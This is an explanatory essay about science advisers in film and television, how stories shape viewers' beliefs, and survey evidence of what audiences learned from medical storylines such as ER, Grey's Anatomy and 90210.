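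After the film came out, companies asked Underkoffler whether the technology was real and whether they could pay him to build it. Kirby says this interest led to funding for Underkoffler's company, Oblong Industries, which built a working version and won a contract with the defence firm Raytheon. The companies had seen the technology in the film, so the film likely had a real effect. But Underkoffler was already working in this field and might have found investors anyway. Kirby also chose the cases that best illustrated his idea, so they can't show how often fictional prototypes fail. And because a new company needs only a few investors, the film could have helped Underkoffler without changing what most of its viewers believed.

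A frightening story can promote a technology too. In *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers. The story angered many supporters of virtual reality, but the director, Brett Leonard, had made the film partly to show what the technology could do. The film's success helped him raise money for an interactive entertainment company. A film that warns about a powerful technology could make some viewers want to build it.

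Scientists also use films to warn the public. In an interview with Byrne in *Too Much Truth*, Kirby compared some disaster films to the Ghost of Christmas Future in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, because they show a terrible future that people can still avoid. But he cautioned that using a story to push the public towards a single position is "just manipulation".

The same risk arises when an adviser is also an advocate. Heinlein had a meteor shower removed from *Destination Moon* because a meteor hitting the ship was about as likely as one hitting a parked car. The cut made the film more accurate about the danger from meteors, but it also made space travel look safer, which suited his purpose. He fought just as hard to keep a speech claiming that whichever country first used the Moon to launch missiles would control the Earth. That claim was much more speculative, and no one has put missiles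 on the Moon since.

### What the US military gets for its equipment

A science adviser normally has no veto, and the Science and Entertainment Exchange doesn't try to police accuracy. If an adviser walks out, the studio can hire another, as happened on *Space Cowboys*. The US military has more bargaining power because it owns equipment that is hard to find elsewhere, such as aircraft carriers and fighter jets. A producer who wants to use it has to submit the script to the Department of Defense, which can ask for changes before it agrees to help. The production pays the extra costs, a military representative supervises the filming, and the department sees the finished film before the public does. For *Top Gun* (1986), the Navy objected to a romance between a pilot and an enlisted woman because it forbids such relationships, so the writers made her a civilian instructor.

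The U.S. Department of Defense can refuse to help a film but can't ban it. The department objected to the story of *Apocalypse Now* (1979), in which the Army sends one officer to kill another, and Francis Ford Coppola made the film without its help. He used helicopters from the Philippine military, which sometimes took them back during filming to fight rebels.

This bargaining power comes with a loss of independence. The department's rules allow it to consider whether a film presents the armed forces realistically and whether it could help recruitment. Its reviewers therefore have a reason to correct mistakes but also to remove embarrassing facts. A film-maker who needs the equipment has a reason to leave such facts out from the first draft onward.

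NASA is in a similar position because it can lend launch sites, astronauts' expertise and its logo. Michael Bay, who directed *Armageddon* (1998), said the film "would not have worked" without NASA's approval. NASA gave it, but the film is still famous for its bad science. NASA has used its bargaining power to protect its image, as in the earlier example of *Red Planet*.

Scientists have occasionally had a veto. According to *Scientists and scientific organizations can become involved in media production*, those who had worked on the atomic bomb could reject any part of the script of *The Beginning or the End* (1947), a film about their work. The studio wanted permission to portray living people, which gave the scientists leverage that most advisers lack. The scientists also had reputations at stake.

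An organisation that wanted more influence over scripts could offer money, locations or publicity in return for changes. It would then need a safeguard against using that influence for its own benefit, such as outside reviewers or a rule limiting its objections to factual errors. An adviser who offers only knowledge has less power, but gives film-makers and audiences less reason to suspect a hidden bargain.

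### When an adviser's name makes errors more believable

Kirby worries that a studio's publicity about its scientists makes a film's inventions more credible. This is a serious objection to science advice. The producer of *Volcano* (1997) said, "We want audiences to believe that they're seeing the real thing", but a scientist Frank interviewed called the film's science "a joke". Frank thinks some consultants, including the one on *Volcano*, seem to have been there purely for publicity.

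Whether an adviser does more good than harm depends on how many errors remain and how much more likely viewers are to believe them. Suppose a film without an adviser would contain ten errors and 10% of viewers would believe each one, so that the average viewer would leave with one false belief. If an adviser corrects four of the errors, the average falls to 0.6. But if publicity about the adviser also doubles the share of viewers who believe each remaining error to 20%, the average rises to 1.2, which is worse than having no adviser. With the same publicity, an adviser who corrected nine errors would still do good, because the average would be only 0.2. The risk is therefore greatest when a studio heavily advertises an adviser who had little influence.

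This calculation leaves out the benefit of viewers believing the accurate parts more. No study seems to have measured how much an adviser's name changes what viewers believe, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Frank's consultants mostly replied that films exist to entertain and that nobody should expect a documentary. Some also trusted the audience's judgment, including a NASA employee who thought most people would sense that something they had never seen NASA do might not be possible yet. That may be true for spaceships, but viewers often have nothing to compare a scene with. In *Finding Nemo* (2003), a whale swallows two fish and blows them out through its blowhole, although a whale's mouth doesn't connect to its lungs. A film-maker interviewed for *Science, fiction, and Santa Claus* didn't know this was impossible until the interviewer mentioned it.

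Consultants can better defend their work by pointing to the errors they removed. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Kirby's book, the filmmakers took kelp out of *Finding Nemo* because it grows in cold water, not in the tropics. Studios would have made most of these films anyway, so a scientist who refused to take part would have left all the errors in.

That argument supports giving advice, but not appearing in the publicity. Hollywood, Health & Society's experts are uncredited, so their names can't make a bad episode more convincing. An adviser who does speak to the press could say which parts of the film are invented.

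Publicity is a particular problem when experts disagree, because a film usually shows only one view. The palaeontologist Jack Horner used *Jurassic Park* (1993) to promote the idea, then controversial and now widely accepted, that birds evolved from dinosaurs. *Jurassic Park III* (2001) followed his view that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a scavenger, which most palaeontologists reject. The same respected expert advised both films, and audiences had no way to tell which of his ideas would hold up.

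## How a story changes what viewers believe

Films and series rarely argue for a conclusion, but some viewers change their beliefs about the real world after watching what happens to the characters. Psychologists have proposed several explanations and tested most of them on people reading short stories, which are cheaper to make and alter than films. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how stories persuade than of how much a film persuades.

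### Absorption in the story

Narrative transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story, with attention, imagination and feelings focused on it. The best-known tests of its effects are in Green and Brock's *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Green and Brock had students at Ohio State University read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students rated 15 statements about their experience, including one about whether their minds had wandered, and answered questions about the real world.

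Across three experiments, students who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common and were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom. The differences were modest. On a 120-point scale of support for restrictions, the more absorbed half scored 8.5, 2.8 and 3.3 points higher than the less absorbed half. The story describes only one murder and gives no figures, so absorbed readers seem to have treated one vivid case as evidence of how common such attacks are.

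Green and Brock checked whether students who already feared psychiatric patients found the story more gripping. Among 50 students, beliefs measured weeks earlier didn't predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, they changed how absorbed people were by having some students look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader while reading a story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice. These students were less absorbed and agreed less with what the story implied about loyalty and friendship. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although a distracting task could weaken a story's effect in other ways too.

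Green and Brock labelled the murder story as a newspaper report, a short story or, in one experiment, a doctor's dream, and the label made little difference. About a third of the students in that experiment later got the label wrong, which may explain part of the result. Even so, knowing that a story is fiction seems to do little to stop people from believing what it implies.

### Characters and arguing back

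Viewers who identify with a character partly lose awareness of themselves and think and feel along with the character. Someone who identifies with a television doctor may adopt the doctor's view of a treatment. *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) cites research in which stories meant to correct false beliefs worked better on people who identified strongly with the main character. But people who already agree with a character may identify more easily, so this doesn't show that identification changed their minds.

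Green and Brock also tested whether readers believed the story because they liked its characters. The more absorbed readers were, the more they liked the murdered girl and her older sibling. But this liking accounted for the link between absorption and belief on only one of four measures, agreement that crime doesn't pay.

Another explanation is that stories discourage people from arguing back. Someone who hears a politician's speech may think of objections to each claim. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people initially believe whatever they read or hear, and that disbelieving it takes extra effort, which an absorbed reader doesn't want to make.

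To test this, they asked 69 students to go back over the murder story and circle any "false notes", meaning parts that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 on average, and the less absorbed half 10.5. But the causation may run the other way, because a reader who keeps noticing false notes will struggle to become absorbed. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man at a college reunion, also found that more absorbed readers tended to see the story as more realistic, but it doesn't show which came first either.

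If noticing errors does break viewers' absorption in a film, advisers can make the film more persuasive by removing those errors. This helps explain why film-makers care far more about mistakes the audience will spot than about other mistakes.

### Repeated exposure

Cultivation is the theory that seeing similar portrayals repeatedly over a long period makes viewers think the real world is more like those portrayals. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed it from research on television violence. One murder in a drama may have little effect, but someone who sees several a week for twenty years may come to think that murder is much more common than it is.

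Researchers cannot randomly assign people to two decades of television, so they mostly compare heavy viewers with light viewers. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, note that many of these studies link television violence to a fear of becoming a victim. This link could again reflect selection bias, since people who are afraid to go out may stay at home and watch more television.

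Experiments can test a smaller part of the theory, that vivid examples outweigh statistics. Appel and Richter describe a 1994 experiment that compared accurate figures about the consequences of car-jackings with descriptions of individual cases. The descriptions distorted people's beliefs about the consequences, and the distortion was greater after a week than immediately afterward.

A single adviser would find it hard to counteract cultivation, because advisers usually work on one storyline at a time. If 99 other storylines make a rare danger look common, correcting the hundredth leaves the overall pattern almost unchanged.

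### Learning false facts from fiction

Stories also contain plain factual claims, and some are wrong. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world. Readers later relied on the stories to answer general-knowledge questions, even where a story contradicted a fairly well-known fact. A later study by Marsh, Balota and Roediger, *Learning facts from fiction*, found that healthy older adults picked up errors in the same way. Accurate facts in the stories also helped people give correct answers.

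People normally keep fact and fiction apart. They do this partly by remembering where they learned something, according to *Memory of fictional information* (2023). That memory fades. In experiments by Marsh, Meade and Roediger, people could usually say shortly after reading which information had come from a story, but they were less accurate after a delay such as a week.

Warnings don't seem to solve the problem. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, told students in advance that the stories might contain errors, and the students relied on the errors just as much. The researchers also tried stories written for sixth-graders, in case the students had been too busy following the plot to check it, but that didn't help either. Making readers look for errors after every sentence did help. Even then, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments on a blog about the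 psychology of fiction, students repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading.

A disclaimer before a film is unlikely to undo much of the effect its errors have on what viewers believe. Correcting the script is more effective because the error never reaches the audience.

According to the same research, absorption in a story makes people more willing to accept what it implies, whether or not it is true. If a more gripping version of an episode leads viewers to accept 15% of its unfamiliar claims instead of 10%, they accept 50% more of those claims, including the false ones. An adviser who makes the laboratory look real and the dialogue sound right, but can't get a false premise changed, may help that premise spread.

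Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, report that stories change beliefs about both their central theme and things that characters mention in passing. Advisers who check only the main plot can miss false claims that viewers will remember.

### Whether the effect grows with time

Most persuasion fades with time, but Appel and Richter thought that persuasion by fiction might grow stronger, because people could remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a story. Psychologists call this delayed growth a sleeper effect.

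In a 2007 experiment, 58 people in Cologne read *The Kidnapping*, a story about a student whose family and friends stage a mock abduction. Its characters make 16 claims about the real world, eight true and eight false. One false claim was that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Each person read one of two versions of the story, and each claim was true in one version and false in the other. Another 23 people read an unrelated story for comparison. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale the same day, and the other half did so two weeks later.

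| | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the truth after reading a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Belief in the truth after reading a true claim | 0.00 | +0.15 |

Each figure is the difference in points from the comparison group. False claims weakened readers' belief in the truth, and the effect was almost twice as large after two weeks. True claims made no clear difference, probably because most readers already believed them. False claims also made readers less certain of their answers at first, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks.

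The evidence for growth is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gap between the effects of true and false claims widened by a statistically significant amount, from 0.34 to 0.76 points. But the effect of false claims alone grew by 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.18 based on the paper's figures, so that growth could easily be due to chance. The two measurements also came from different people.

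A broader analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a factual message and tested people both immediately and between one day and six months later. The advantage of stories was about the same at both times. This isn't a direct replication, because the difference would also have stayed the same if both kinds of message had faded or grown equally. It is reasonable to expect false beliefs from fiction to last at least a couple of weeks, but not to count on them getting stronger.

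### How large the effects are

Oschatz and Marker report standardised differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Immediately after exposure, stories had a larger effect than factual messages, with a difference of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). At the later test, the difference was 0.16.

If half of the people who received the factual message support a policy, a difference of 0.14 means that about 56% of those who received the story would support it, assuming opinions follow a bell curve. In an audience of 10 million, roughly 560,000 more people would support the policy after the story than after the factual message.

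This average covers attitudes and intentions as well as beliefs. For beliefs alone, the immediate difference was only 0.02 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). Stories were better than factual messages at changing how people felt and what they planned to do, but not clearly better at changing what they believed.

Stories can still teach people something. An earlier meta-analysis, which also included comparisons with no message at all, found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs that matched it, in 37 studies with 7,376 participants. That equals a standardised difference of about 0.35, enough to raise the share who hold a belief from 50% to about 63%. For an organisation that mainly wants people to know a fact, a story's advantage may be that millions will choose to watch it, when few would choose to read a leaflet.

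Two other results from Oschatz and Marker should limit expectations for film and television. The immediate advantage of stories over factual messages was 0.23 in print but only 0.08 when people watched or heard them, though that difference could be chance. Stories were also more absorbing than factual messages, but this accounted for only about 0.01 of their immediate advantage and had no detectable role later, so a gripping film won't necessarily change minds. The researchers had few studies to work with, however, and absorption may matter more than these results suggest.

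### When a moving story changes little

An experiment on climate change shows how far feelings and opinions can diverge. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report, a letter from a stranger living in 2050, or a letter from their own child in 2050. An AI model wrote the letters. Every version described one future in which society acts on climate change and another in which it doesn't. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

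Both letters increased empathy for people living in 2050. But average support for a package of climate policies differed by no more than 0.05 points on a seven-point scale across the three groups. Parents who read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but that difference could be due to chance. A letter from the reader's own child worked no better than one from a stranger.

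The letters may have partly worked against their purpose. Their readers rated the good future as less likely than readers of the report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, it suggests that any frightening film risks making viewers care more about a danger while also convincing them that nothing can be done.

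Of the 2,422 parents who passed the initial checks, the experiment's main analysis included only the 1,654 who opened both futures. That left 659 in the report group but 480 in the group with letters from a child. The researchers had planned this exclusion, but it is a weakness because it could have made the groups less alike than random assignment had made them. The letters were also compared with a report containing the same information, so the result doesn't show that they had no effect.

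In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had more success with a more active kind of story. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested details. One preregistered experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that delayed a medical appointment. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants in each experiment read a ready-made story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

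Both topics felt closer to people's own lives after they had written about them. Compared with the ready-made story, the gain was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy views were much less alike:

| Effect on policy views, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
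| Compared with writing about something else | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject. Their explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different stories and questions. Both measured opinions only immediately afterwards, and writing a story about oneself is very different from watching a film. If the explanation is right, a drama is most likely to change opinions on a subject that few viewers have thought about, and viewers are also most likely to believe its mistakes on such a subject.

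Participants' comments also show the value of getting details right. The science-funding story included a 14-month wait for a specialist, which helped some people imagine the problem but made others reject the story. One participant found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy behind it. An adviser could suggest a credible figure and make sure the plot shows what caused the disaster.

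Accurate but irrelevant details can mislead people. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues gave 379 people ten clues, one at a time, and paid them for accurate estimates of how likely each of two possibilities was. For some participants, the clues concerned two suspects in a series of thefts. A clue naming a suspect was right 60% of the time, so after three clues against one man and none against the other, there was a 77% chance that the first man was guilty. A quarter of the clues named nobody and revealed nothing about who was guilty. After one of these, the estimate should have stayed at 77%, but many people went back to exactly 50%, as if they had learned nothing from the earlier clues.

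The researchers classified 37% of the people in this group as habitually resetting their estimates in this way. When other participants read the same story with the message "no new information" in place of the empty clues, only 9% did so. In a version that used coloured balls drawn from an urn instead of a story, the figure was 22%. People therefore went wrong when the story presented something irrelevant as a clue, not simply because they were reading a story.

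Thrillers use many such clues to keep the audience guessing. In a film about a real danger, these clues could leave viewers less sure of a warning that the rest of the plot supports, even if an adviser had confirmed every detail. The experiment can't show how often this happens in a cinema, where viewers aren't told the odds or asked to keep track of them.

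## What viewers learn from medical storylines written with expert help

Medical dramas provide the best evidence of what people learn from real broadcasts, because researchers have repeatedly surveyed the audiences of popular series before and after an episode aired. Some of the first large surveys concerned *ER*, an American hospital drama. In an episode from April 1997, a date-rape victim asks how she can avoid pregnancy. She learns that a heavy dose of ordinary birth control pills, taken within three days, can reduce her chance of becoming pregnant by 75%. The scene lasts almost three minutes, with about twenty seconds on the pills.

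The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health charity now known as KFF, learned about the episode in advance from one of the show's writer-producers. It telephoned 700 regular viewers, some before the broadcast and others afterwards, according to KFF's *Documenting the Power of Television*. It asked them whether a woman could do anything to prevent pregnancy after unprotected sex. Before the episode, 50% said yes, and a week later 67% did, according to KFF's *The Impact of TV's Health Content* (2002), an excerpt from a journal article by Mollyann Brodie and colleagues (2001). With about 350 people in each sample, the margin of error on the 17-point rise is about 7 points, too small to account for the rise. Among people who had seen the episode and knew about emergency contraception, 20% named *ER* as a source without prompting. But when KFF surveyed a third group two and a half months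 later, the share answering yes was back to 50%.

The foundation repeated the exercise in February 2000 with an even shorter scene. In less than a minute, a nurse tells a teenager with cervical cancer that the disease could be related to human papilloma virus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection. The share of regular viewers who had heard of HPV rose from 24% to 47% in the following week, and the share who could define it correctly rose from 9% to 28%. Six weeks after the episode, the figures had fallen to 38% and 16%.

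KFF concluded that repetition is the key to making such knowledge last. That is plausible, but neither study tested it, since each followed a single episode. Hollywood, Health & Society lists a study that provides some evidence. In late 2005, *ER* and *Grey's Anatomy*, another hospital drama, broadcast storylines about breast cancer genes within weeks of each other, and people who saw both knew more about the risk. However, people who watched both shows may already have been more interested in medicine.

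### A teenager's diet in *ER*

In 2004 the writers of *ER* asked Hollywood, Health & Society how common high blood pressure and heart disease were among overweight teenagers. The program arranged a call with George Mensah, a senior official at the CDC, and a briefing by several public health experts. The writers then created Elgin, an overweight teenager who comes to the hospital with a burn from his job at a fast-food restaurant and learns he has high blood pressure. A doctor tells him to exercise and eat more fruit and vegetables. Near the end of his third and last episode, Elgin briefly mentions "5 A Day", a government campaign to get people to eat five servings of fruit and vegetables a day.

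In *Evaluating a Minor Storyline on ER About Teen Obesity*, Valente, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 807 television viewers online before and after the storyline. One question asked what "5 A Day" meant and offered wrong answers such as walking five blocks or drinking five glasses of water.

| Share who knew what "5 A Day" meant | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched *ER* (421 people) | 72.1% | 80.2% | +8.1 |
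| Never watched it (386 people) | 68.3% | 74.2% | +5.9 |

If the researchers had surveyed only viewers, they would have credited *ER* with a gain of 8 points. Because non-viewers also improved, the researchers attributed only 2.2 points to the show. Much of the rest probably came from the first survey, which may have made people curious about the answer. Among people who answered only one of the two surveys, the share who were right was almost the same before the storyline (68.5%) as after it (69.2%).

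Valente and colleagues point out that 2.2 percentage points is a large effect for an audience of 24.8 million, given how little the advice cost. That would be about 550,000 people. But the paper's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, so viewers may have learned nothing about "5 A Day" from the storyline. The link between watching and knowledge was clearer among men, who knew less at the start. Viewers did not care more about nutrition than non-viewers did.

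Most viewers already knew the answer, and those who didn't had many other chances to learn it. In the first five months of 2004, American broadcasters ran more than 1,000 items on obesity, and newspapers and magazines published 883 articles.

### A fact about HIV in *Grey's Anatomy*

The Kaiser Family Foundation's next study was about a fact that few viewers knew, and this time the foundation helped to put it into the script. The foundation and the director of medical research at *Grey's Anatomy* wanted a topic that suited the show, that the public understood poorly and that a survey could easily measure, according to The Health Care Blog's *You’ve heard of subliminal advertising, but what about subliminal educating for health?* (2008). They chose the risk that a pregnant woman with HIV will pass the virus to her baby, which is about 25% without treatment but less than 2% with it.

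The foundation's researchers then met the show's writers and staff. The group included a doctor who specialised in high-risk pregnancies and a young woman with HIV who had recently given birth to a healthy baby, according to CBS News' *Grey's Anatomy Raises Health Awareness*. WNYC's *The Woman Behind a Secret Grey's Anatomy Experiment* profiles Jennifer Jako, the mother behind the storyline. She had appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* when six months pregnant, and learned from the reaction how little the public knew about HIV and pregnancy.

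In the episode, which aired on May 1, 2008, a woman with HIV learns she is pregnant and demands an abortion because she is afraid of infecting her child. Her doctor, Izzie Stevens, explains that with the right treatment she has a 98% chance of having a healthy baby. *Evidence-Based Television* (Holtz, 2008) describes the storyline as minor, with only three brief scenes, but the characters repeat the 98% figure.

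The foundation surveyed three separate samples of 500 regular viewers. The surveys took place one week before the episode, one week after it and six weeks after it, according to KFF's *Television as a Health Educator* (2008). Interviewers asked viewers how likely a woman with HIV who receives proper treatment is to have a baby without the virus, according to SIECUS's *The Effectiveness of Placing Health Information in Popular TV Shows*. Any answer above 90% counted as correct. The share of viewers who answered correctly rose from 15% before the episode to 61% a week after it, then fell to 45% at six weeks.

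The immediate gain of 46 points has a margin of error of about 5 points. Nobody answered the questions twice, so the first survey couldn't have taught anyone the answer. The study had no comparison group of non-viewers, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have taught so many people this fact in two weeks. Of those surveyed after the episode, 17% gave the exact figure of 98%, which suggests that they learned it from the show. Victoria Rideout, who led the study, told ABC News that she was "absolutely astounded" (Childs, 2008, *'Grey's Anatomy' Lesson?*).

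Opinions changed too. The share of viewers who agreed that it is irresponsible for a woman who knows she has HIV to have a baby fell from 61% to 34%, but had risen to 47% six weeks later. Many of those who objected had probably believed that the baby was likely to be infected, so the episode gave them a reason to change their minds.

The foundation estimated that more than 8 million people learned the fact, based on an audience of about 17.5 million. The same calculation gives about 5.3 million at six weeks, when the gain had fallen to 30 points. Both estimates assume that occasional viewers learned as much as the regular viewers in the survey.

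This is the strongest result in the field, but it is close to a best case. The organisers chose a fact that few people knew, which left plenty of room for improvement. The message was good news, and the character's decision depended on it. It was also a single number, which is easier to put in one line of dialogue than most expert advice.

### How long the knowledge lasts

The foundation's studies are also the best source on how quickly viewers forget. The last column below shows how much of the first week's change remained at the final survey.

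| Series and question | Before | One week after | Final survey | Change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*: knew pregnancy was preventable after sex | 50% | 67% | 50% (2½ months) | None |
| *ER*: had heard of HPV | 24% | 47% | 38% (6 weeks) | 61% |
| *ER*: could define HPV | 9% | 28% | 16% (6 weeks) | 37% |
| *Grey's Anatomy*: knew the chance of a healthy baby | 15% | 61% | 45% (6 weeks) | 65% |
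| *Grey's Anatomy*: thought motherhood with HIV irresponsible | 61% | 34% | 47% (6 weeks) | 52% |

On these figures, viewers still remember between a third and two thirds of what they learned from an episode six weeks later. The only survey taken after a longer gap found no remaining gain in knowledge. Viewers might have remembered the *Grey's Anatomy* message longer than the *ER* one, since it was longer and mattered more to the plot, but the foundation didn't follow its viewers past six weeks. A health agency shouldn't assume that one episode is enough for people to remember a fact when they need it, which could be years later.

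### Breast cancer genes in *90210*

In 2012 the teen drama *90210* ran an eight-episode storyline about BRCA mutations, inherited changes that greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Silver, an 18-year-old whose mother, grandmother and aunt all died of breast cancer, learns from a genetic test that she has a mutation and must decide whether to have her breasts removed as a precaution. The writers contacted Hollywood, Health & Society early on, and it put them in touch with experts at the CDC.

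*From the small screen to breast cancer screening* (Rosenthal, de Castro Buffington and Cole) evaluated the storyline in two studies. In the first, the researchers asked women on a market research panel to watch one episode online and answer questions within two days. The analysis covered 236 women, whose median age was 48 and most of whom had never watched the series. Among those who answered questions about breast cancer both before and after the episode, the share who had heard of "the BRCA gene" rose from 19.0% to 50.4%.

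The researchers also included a check that most evaluations lack. Before watching, 115 of the women answered only questions about themselves. After the same episode, just 28.7% of them had heard of the gene. If the two groups were alike at the start, the episode raised awareness by 9.7 points and the first survey accounted for the other 21.7, since reading the question "Have you ever heard of the BRCA gene?" was enough to make someone aware of it.

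The first survey accounts for about two thirds of the 31.4-point rise, or 21.7 points. Rosenthal and colleagues call its effect "fairly modest" compared with that of the episode, but they compare the 21.7 points with the full 31.4, which already includes them. With groups this small, the remaining 9.7 points could be due to chance. The same problem could explain much of the 20-point gain in the *Madam Secretary* study.

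Some of the other results are more convincing. After the episode, more women knew that family history increases the risk of breast cancer (96.7%, up from 84.3%), and agreement that breast removal can be a preventive measure also increased. Taking the first survey had no detectable effect on these answers. The episode also made women more afraid of the consequences of having the mutation but changed no other attitude.

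For the second study, the researchers recruited 494 fans aged 18 to 34 through the show's Facebook pages. Only 56 had seen none of the four most informative episodes. Fans who had seen more of these episodes were more likely to have heard of the gene and to have found out about their family history of breast cancer, but no more likely to say they planned to get tested or screened. The fans watched at home by choice, which makes the study more realistic than the first, but a woman whose mother had breast cancer might both follow the storyline more closely and know more about the disease.

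Expert help didn't make the storyline fully accurate. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, a viewer could have concluded that every woman should take the test, although doctors recommended it only for women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer. The storyline also presented breast removal as the only response to a positive result, when a woman can instead choose more frequent screening or preventive drugs. A survey of how many viewers have heard of the gene would count the storyline as a success even if it also persuaded some of them that surgery was their only option.

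### Organ donation and the end of life in *The Pitt*

The 2025 survey about *The Pitt* mainly covered attitudes and actions. In one storyline, the parents of a brain-dead 19-year-old gradually accept his death and agree to donate his organs. In the other, a man with pneumonia has left instructions not to put him on a breathing machine. His adult children overrule him, watch him suffer and finally let him die.

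Rosenthal and colleagues found that 26.9% of people who had seen at least part of the organ donation storyline had looked for information about organ donation, and 17.2% had posted about it on social media. Among viewers of the end-of-life storyline, 38.8% had looked for information about end-of-life planning and 15.3% had shared some. These rates were two to three times those of non-viewers. Viewers also had more favourable attitudes and were more likely to say they intended to make plans or talk to their families. The differences were largest among Black viewers, although the family in the organ donation storyline was white.

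The researchers were surprised to find that people who had seen the end of either storyline were less likely to have looked for or shared information than people who had seen only part. If the stories cause people to act, seeing more of them should normally lead to more action. Evaluations of *ER* and *90210* used that pattern as evidence that the show was responsible, so the opposite pattern here ought to count as evidence that these storylines were not.

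Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that emotions explain the difference. People who saw the end were more likely to feel sadness or empathy, and viewers who felt these emotions were less likely to act. People who saw only part were more likely to feel hope or identify with a character, and those viewers acted more. A sad ending may leave people feeling that the matter is settled. The difference could also come from people who say yes to almost everything in online surveys, since they could have claimed both to have seen a few episodes and to have looked up organ donation. The researchers tried to remove people who hadn't watched, but respondents needed to answer only two of four questions about the show correctly.

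The survey asked about actions taken at any time in 2025, so it could have counted people who looked up organ donation before they watched the show.

An earlier experiment avoided most of these problems. The same center, working with the non-profit End Well, recruited people who didn't watch two other series and showed them a few clips from those shows. Each person saw clips from either an end-of-life storyline or an unrelated one, chosen at random. Those who saw the end-of-life clips were more likely to talk to their families about the care they would want. This makes it more believable that *The Pitt* had a similar effect, but we can't tell from it how large that effect was.

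### What viewers say they did

Most evidence that medical dramas change behaviour comes from asking people what they did, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Valente and colleagues asked people whether they had done anything from a list, such as exercising more or eating more fruit, "after seeing something on ER". Of those who had watched the most, 35% said yes, compared with 12% of those who hadn't watched at all. But a person who never watches *ER* can't truthfully say yes, so this difference would exist even if the show had no effect on anyone's diet. When the researchers asked everyone how often they ate fruit and vegetables, they found no overall difference between viewers and non-viewers, although men who watched more reported eating better.

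In the first *90210* study, 11.9% of the women said the episode had led them to make a doctor's appointment to discuss their risk of breast cancer. They had watched it no more than two days earlier, so some may have been describing an appointment they only meant to make. The study also had no comparison group.

Claims about behaviour also tend to become exaggerated as other people repeat them. In the *Grey's Anatomy* survey, 17% of viewers, or about 3 million people, said that something on the show had once led them to look for information or speak to a health professional. SIECUS, a sex education group, reported that more than 3 million had gone to a doctor, but only 9% of viewers had spoken to a doctor or other professional. TheWrap ran the headline *‘The Pitt’ Boosts Organ Donation Sign-Ups and End-of-Life Conversations Among Viewers*, although the survey had measured intentions to register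 as a donor.

Other people's records are more reliable. In a 2001 KFF survey of 2,608 American doctors, one in five said patients very or somewhat often wanted to talk about diseases or treatments from entertainment shows. Online searches, which can be counted without relying on anyone's memory, rose 41% for a national hotline after a *Grey's Anatomy* episode about sexual assault, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How a ‘Grey’s Anatomy’ episode boosted sexual assault awareness*. But the episode ended with its lead actress giving out the hotline's number, so her announcement may have prompted more of the searches than the story did. The surge of calls after *The Bold and the Beautiful* also followed an on-screen number. These cases suggest that viewers are most likely to act when a show gives them something simple to do straight away.

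A storyline can also influence policy without changing many viewers' behaviour. In 2005, *ER* featured a patient navigator, someone who guides cancer patients through the health system. According to Hollywood, Health & Society, a congressional committee watched clips of the episode before Congress passed a law on patient navigators that year. Congress might well have passed the law anyway.

### Good, bad and mixed effects

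Evaluations of advised storylines cover a selective sample of medical television. Beth Hoffman and colleagues (2017) systematically reviewed studies of fictional medical programs, whether or not an expert had advised them. Of the 19 studies, they classified 6 (32%) as finding a positive influence on health knowledge, attitudes or behaviour, 2 (11%) as finding a negative one and 11 (58%) as finding a mixed one. Movieguide's *If You Watch GREY’S ANATOMY, You Might Think You’re an Medical Expert* quotes these percentages.

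Positive results were three times as common as negative ones, but mixed results outnumbered both combined. The same series can teach viewers about a disease and give them false hopes about resuscitation. A count of studies also doesn't measure the size of the effects, and it gives a small survey of fans the same weight as a careful experiment. If researchers mostly test the storylines they expect to work, positive effects will be more common in the studies than among medical storylines in general.

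### Programs that evaluate their own work

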